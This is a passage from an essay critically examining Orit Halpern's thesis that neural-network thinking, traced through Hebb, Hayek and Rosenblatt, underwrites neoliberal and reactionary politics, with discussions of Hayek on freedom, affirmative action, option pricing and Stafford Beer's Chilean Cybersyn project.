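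Hayek took part in a different meeting, a University of Illinois symposium on self-organization held at about the same time. He and Rosenblatt may have met at one of these events in the early 1960s, but Hayek's influence began earlier, since Rosenblatt had already named him as a source in 1958.

### Descent, influence or climate

Hebb, Hayek and Rosenblatt do not form a single line of direct influence. Neither Hayek's essay on markets nor the origins of *The Sensory Order* came from Hebb. Hayek was one of several influences on Rosenblatt, and his partial influence came through psychology.

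The case for a shared intellectual climate is stronger, and it can be made more specific than Halpern makes it. For example, Rosenblatt took his model of the neuron from McCulloch and Pitts, Hayek read McCulloch while extending his theory of mind, and Bruder and Halpern think that Hebb was apparently influenced by the same work. Authors with a common source will often resemble one another without copying. Rosenblatt gave much the same explanation himself. He said that his basic assumptions were not unique and attributed their similarity to other theories to a "common heritage" in philosophy, psychology, physiology and technology.

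His list does not include economics. These sources document a setting of brain research, engineering and military funding, which Hayek entered as a theorist of the nervous system. This supports Halpern's view that the three men were symptoms of a wider change in ideas about the mind, but it does not yet show that neoliberalism was part of what they shared.

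## From trust in networks to reactionary politics

Even if Rosenblatt had taken all his ideas from Hayek, it would not follow that people who trust neural networks should oppose affirmative action. Halpern gets from one to the other in four steps, set out most fully in the 2023 version of her argument. First, individuals reason badly and see little, so networks should decide. Second, freedom means that the state leaves people alone and they can join the market. Third, nobody inside the market can see structural injustice, so a planned remedy only interferes with the market's learning. Fourth, the neural net makes all of this look natural.

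Halpern attributes these beliefs to neoliberalism and does not hold them herself. Each step therefore fails if neoliberals did not believe it or if it does not lead to the next one.

### Limited individuals

Hayek's 1945 essay supports only half of the first step. The people he describes see little of the economy, but they have local knowledge that planners lack. They also have their own aims. In a passage that Halpern quotes, Hayek writes of using resources "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". This is a reason to leave decisions with individuals. The market coordinates those decisions without setting people's aims.

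Halpern's description fits Hayek's last book better. In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), Hayek called the world market "transcendent" and wrote that it far surpassed "our understanding, wishes, purposes". Hancock (2024) quotes these words in *Spontaneity and Control*, which compares Hayek with the cybernetician Stafford Beer. A market that surpasses people's purposes sounds much more like an intelligence that should overrule them. But Hayek wrote this after the 1950s to 1970s, when Halpern thinks the ideas changed.

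### Deferral to nonhuman reason

The limits of individual judgement become political when somebody cites them as a reason to leave a decision to a market or machine that supposedly has more information. One might call this deferral to nonhuman reason. Halpern finds it in a remark by the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead that Hayek quoted in 1945. Whitehead rejected the truism that people should always think about what they are doing, and wrote that civilization advances as people become able to perform a greater number of important operations "without thinking about them". Halpern takes the quotation as a sign that Hayek imagined a world full of data that could run increasingly without human consciousness.

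Whitehead made the remark in a 1911 introduction to mathematics, while explaining the value of good notation. Someone who can do long multiplication without thinking about why it works has more attention left for the problem. He compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which need fresh horses and should come only at decisive moments. On this view, people automate some operations so that they can think harder about others.

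Hayek stretched the point to cover prices, and the habits and rules that people follow without understanding them. Someone who doesn't know why a price has risen can't easily tell whether it should have, so Halpern is right that Hayek wanted much of social life to work without anyone understanding it. But he still expected people to choose what they used it for.

Halpern has better evidence of deferral from the New York Stock Exchange, where people did use trust in machines as an argument against government. The exchange introduced computerized trading desks in the 1960s, and officials hoped that computers would save the securities industry from regulation. They thought that if a machine followed the rules, nobody would need to oversee it. However, these computers followed fixed rules that people had written, so the example does not show that neural networks played any special part.

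The historian Quinn Slobodian describes a more recent form of deferral in *Garden, Swarm, Factory*, an essay for The Ideas Letter. Hayek's followers used the limits of knowledge to argue against redistribution and long-term planning. According to Slobodian, people who favour rule by algorithm accept the same limits but conclude that "we must trust the machine". *What went wrong with the Silicon Valley right*, by the political scientist Henry Farrell, similarly describes a cult of progress in which markets and AI replace the state as objects of worship.

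This conclusion is not Hayek's, and his doubts about planners would also apply to a company with an AI system. The company chooses the objective its system pursues, whereas a market combines the choices of many people who want different things.

### Hayek on freedom

In Halpern's second step, the meaning of freedom changes from the exercise of reasoned judgement to freedom from coercion and "the freedom to become part of the market or network". She cites Hayek's *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), which supports some of this account.

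Hayek did define freedom as the absence of coercion. But he thought people were coerced when someone else controlled their circumstances so tightly that they had to serve that person's ends instead of following their own plans. A free person therefore still makes plans, much like the reasoning individual of older liberalism. Private individuals can also coerce people, as the state can. Hayek's example was the owner of the only spring in an oasis, who could make the other inhabitants do almost anything for water.

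Hayek also thought that freedom needed a state. The government had to use some coercion to prevent worse coercion, and had to do so through general rules that people could know in advance. In a passage that Hancock quotes, Hayek describes order arising when people deal with one another freely, limited only by laws that bind everyone equally. Halpern leaves out this rule of law, which makes Hayek look closer to an anarchist than he was.

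The book supports Halpern on another point, because it comes close to valuing people's freedom for what the network learns from it. Hayek rested his case for liberty mainly on human ignorance, and said there would be little case for it if people could know everything that affected their wishes. On his account, freedom is valuable because it lets a society discover things that nobody could have planned.

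Freedom still does not logically lead to reactionary politics. If freedom includes being able to join the market, then a law that stops employers from turning away Black applicants makes people freer. Halpern recognizes this. She writes that Hayek's idea could be taken to require "legal and humane infrastructures" that give everyone access, but that neoliberals did not take it that way, and she cites the deregulation of the 1980s under Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher. Her case therefore depends on what governments did with the idea, and she would need to show that they deregulated because of Hayek's theory of knowledge, since both leaders had plenty of other reasons to do so.

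### The affirmative-action argument

Affirmative action policies take race, sex or a similar characteristic into account to widen access to jobs or education. Halpern argues that neoliberal ideas about knowledge make these policies look illegitimate. If every person's view is subjective and partial, nobody can see the structure of society, so nobody can identify an injustice in it or plan a remedy. Only the market can respond, and an attempt to help it along becomes, in her 2025 wording, "a conspiracy against emergence, economy, and intelligence".

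But a person can see that part of the economy is unfair without seeing all of it. Researchers can send employers pairs of applications that are identical except for the name, then compare how many replies each name gets. A follower of Hayek could answer that this reveals discrimination but not what a particular remedy would do. That is a fair warning, but it applies to many other policies too. It is a reason to test remedies on a small scale first.

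The comparison with neural networks might even favour affirmative action. A perceptron can learn from its errors only because an experimenter or an automatic procedure identifies them, and a network trained on biased hiring records will keep repeating the bias until somebody changes the data or the goal. If a society learned this way, affirmative action could be part of its training. The weak point of this reply is that the experimenter knows the right answer, while people disagree about what a fair distribution of jobs would look like.

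Hayek's own objections to such policies rested mainly on his views about law and justice and had little to do with neurons. In *The Constitution of Liberty*, he argued that people differ, so treating them equally under the law will leave them in unequal positions, and a government could equalize their positions only by treating them differently. In *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976), he added that only human conduct can be just or unjust. Nobody intends the overall distribution of income in a market, so he thought it made no sense to call that distribution unjust.

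Hayek's 1976 argument is very close to Halpern's third step, and her case would be stronger if she had cited it in the 2023 or 2025 version. The one difference from her account is that Hayek's argument rests on nobody having intended the result, so even someone who could see the whole of society would find no injustice.

The earlier argument, about equal treatment, has mattered most in American law. When the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in 2023, the majority relied on the guarantee of equal protection rather than a theory of how markets learn.

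### The neural net as nature

The last step in Halpern's argument is that the neural net makes it seem natural to reject state action. Because it models both the mind and the market, it can make an institution people built, such as the New York Stock Exchange, look like a product of evolution. Interfering with the market then seems as foolish as rearranging someone's neurons.

This claim is about persuasion, so the best evidence for it would be people whom the comparison persuaded. Neither the 2023 nor the 2025 version quotes an opponent of affirmative action who appealed to neural networks. The comparison can also persuade people of the opposite. As Bruder and Halpern point out, Hebb intended his work as an attack on racist intelligence tests and on the belief that genes fix a person's abilities. If experience rewires the brain, bad schools do real damage and better ones can repair some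 of it, which makes public intervention look natural.

Halpern adds that financial instruments naturalize the same politics, as part of what she calls the "financialization of cognition". Fischer Black's 1986 article on noise supports her, because he did think that markets need people who trade on bad information. But she misreads the Black-Scholes option formula. Black and Scholes began from the principle that if the market prices options correctly, nobody can make "sure profits" by combining them with other holdings. Halpern reasons that because people do make money, options must be mispriced, and mispricing must be essential to markets. But most profits involve risk, so they are not sure profits, and Black and Scholes ruled out sure profits to derive the correct price. As a simplified example, suppose that a share costs $100 and will soon be worth either $120 or $80, that interest is zero,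 and that an option gives its owner the right to buy the share for $100. Someone who buys half a share for $50 and sells one option will end up with $40 either way, since $60 − $20 = $40 and $40 − $0 = $40. The option must therefore cost $10. At $12, the seller would spend $38 to receive a certain $40. Halpern is right that the price does not depend on how likely the share is to rise.

### Stafford Beer and Chile

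Stafford Beer believed in self-organization as firmly as Hayek did but was a socialist, so he is a good test of whether the idea favors a particular politics. The two men met once, at the University of Illinois symposium in 1960, where Beer presented a plan for an automatic factory with an artificial "brain" that would learn to keep the company alive in a changing market. Beer wrote in his diary that Hayek had called the approach "a revelation" compared with the usual methods. Beer's account is the only evidence for this, but Hancock finds it plausible because their views on knowledge were so similar.

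Beer meant the brain literally. He hoped to connect a factory to a colony of living creatures, whose spontaneous responses to market signals would guide production. In one experiment he fed iron filings to water fleas so that he could influence them with a magnetic field. The fleas excreted the filings, the water filled with tiny magnets, and any organization that had begun to form collapsed.

Like Hayek, Beer thought that nobody could fully know an economy. He concluded that a planner should treat it as a black box and train it by trial and error until it produced the desired result, which could be socialism. In the early 1970s he went to work for Salvador Allende, the elected socialist president of Chile. Nueva Región's *Salvador Allende quiso crear una internet socialista* describes his project there, Cybersyn, as a digital system for managing production in nationalized companies. Beer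 also proposed giving citizens dials to tell the government how happy they were. In lectures in 1973, he still used the nervous system as a model, but he imagined its nerves running from a "governmental brain" throughout the country.

General Augusto Pinochet's coup ended the project in September 1973. Hayek visited Pinochet's Chile in 1977 and later told the newspaper *El Mercurio* that he preferred "a liberal dictator to democratic government lacking liberalism". The regime publicized its 1980 constitution as "the Constitution of Liberty", the title of Hayek's book. Hancock writes that Beer wanted to centralize the economy for the sake of political freedom, while Hayek accepted centralized political power for the sake of economic freedom.

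Beer accepted much of Halpern's first step and gave biology as large a role as anyone she discusses in her fourth. He rejected the second and third steps because he thought people could choose a network's goals and judge its results. Trust in self-organization therefore leads to reactionary politics only when combined with something else, such as a belief that the market's results need no correction. Hancock concludes that self-organization "did not make neoliberalism" and that neoliberals took the idea over by force in the 1970s. Chile does connect Hayek to a right-wing authoritarian government, but soldiers made that connection possible.

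### Links to the right

Halpern's descriptions of her work give few details about the movements she has in mind, even when they name the alt-right, as in the abstract of *The Ideology of the Neural Network*. Dartmouth's summary of the 2025 lecture refers only to "contemporary politics and society". In the abstract of her Berlin lecture *Neural 'Freedoms'*, Halpern (2023) connects machine learning with "post-1970s alt-Right discourses" and says that the new logic does not simply repeat older eugenics and racism.

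Slobodian's book *Hayek's Bastards* (2025) covers people and organizations in much more detail. It begins with the Mont Pelerin Society, which Hayek inspired. According to the *London Review of Books* review, the society's members feared that Western democracies had won the Second World War by adopting central planning and other habits of their rivals. Slobodian follows neoliberals who, after the Cold War, saw movements for racial and sexual equality as the next threat. These neoliberals, including Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, used genetics, evolutionary psychology and IQ research to argue that inequality was natural. Ley writes in *Bastards!*, a review of the book, that the founders and their later followers share "a commitment to inequality".

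This history supports Halpern's claim that parts of the far right grew out of neoliberalism. But it makes the neural network an unlikely link between the two, because Slobodian's neoliberals appealed to a hardwired human nature, while Hebb held that experience rewires the brain. To show that the new logic is more than old racism, Halpern needs examples of her own, since Slobodian's mostly show old racism among neoliberals.

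In 2021, Bruder and Halpern linked the wish to make networks smaller and safer with isolationism and with QAnon, a far-right conspiracy movement. They wrote that markets and reactionary politics "seek volatility without diversity". They did not document the link. They also described the politics of "Making America Great" as nostalgia for a time when central command could control networks and close borders, which is nearly the opposite of trusting a network to run itself.

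They were more convincing on engineering. In 1989, Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla introduced "optimal brain damage", a technique that removes the weights that matter least to a neural network's performance. A network can lose half its weights and work as well as before, on average. Later researchers at Google and the Mila institute in Montreal found that removing many weights hurt performance most on rare kinds of example. This could make face recognition or medical diagnosis worse for minorities while the overall score stays high. The harm is real, but it comes from judging a network by its average score, and engineers can change that without rejecting Hayek's ideas.

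The technology executives now associated with the right do not seem especially fond of unplanned networks. In his Ideas Letter essay, Slobodian argues that Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel would rather model society on a factory, with one person in control. Musk disliked how unruly Twitter was and bought the company, and Thiel has said that competition is for losers.

The technology critic Evgeny Morozov replied to this essay, not to the book, in *The Race That Never Ends*. He objects that Hayek always distinguished markets, which nobody designs, from deliberately designed firms, so Musk's views on running a factory don't show what neoliberals want for society. Morozov thinks neoliberals have always believed in competition, including competition between civilizations. In 1960 the columnist Walter Lippmann worried that Americans would grow soft without the Soviet challenge, and Thiel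 now warns that "wokeness" weakens the United States against China.

If Morozov is right, opposition to equality can come from a fear of losing a race, without any theory about the knowledge in networks. Adrian Daub, a Stanford professor, gives a simpler explanation in an interview for Straight White American Jesus' *Governing Without Accountability* (2026). He attributes the rightward move of a few technology billionaires to their resentment of social pressure after the pandemic and of the MeToo movement. Halpern's account might still explain which arguments such people find attractive, but it is less likely to explain why they moved right.

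### Halpern's alternative

Halpern hopes for change because people program computers and therefore plan them. *Orit Halpern on Agentic Imaginaries* (New Models, 2025) summarizes her view that these technologies are "neither inevitable nor inhuman". This answers anyone who treats a trained network as a force of nature. It is less of an answer to Hayek, who agreed that people could design the rules of a spontaneous order and denied only that they could determine its detailed results. Engineers similarly choose the data, the goal and the learning rule without being able to foresee everything the network will do, but they can still be responsible for those choices.

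She also hopes that shared debt could become a basis for solidarity, an idea she takes from the cultural theorist Randy Martin. Before the crisis of 2008, financial instruments tied middle-class and poor homeowners together, making them vulnerable to one another's losses. Halpern thinks such ties could support politics less favourable to the market, and mentions Occupy, Black Lives Matter and the 2019 protests against austerity in Chile as attempts at this. But the same ties can produce resentment. In February 2009 the television commentator Rick Santelli denounced a plan to help people who could not pay their mortgages, speaking from a Chicago trading floor. His outburst helped to start the Tea Party, a right-wing movement against taxes and public spending.

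Halpern's closest statement on human control of AI is on the TU Dresden project page. She wants to move from asking whether technology will replace humans to asking what forms of humans and machines are desired, "And by whom? And for whom?" She takes no position on AI safety there.
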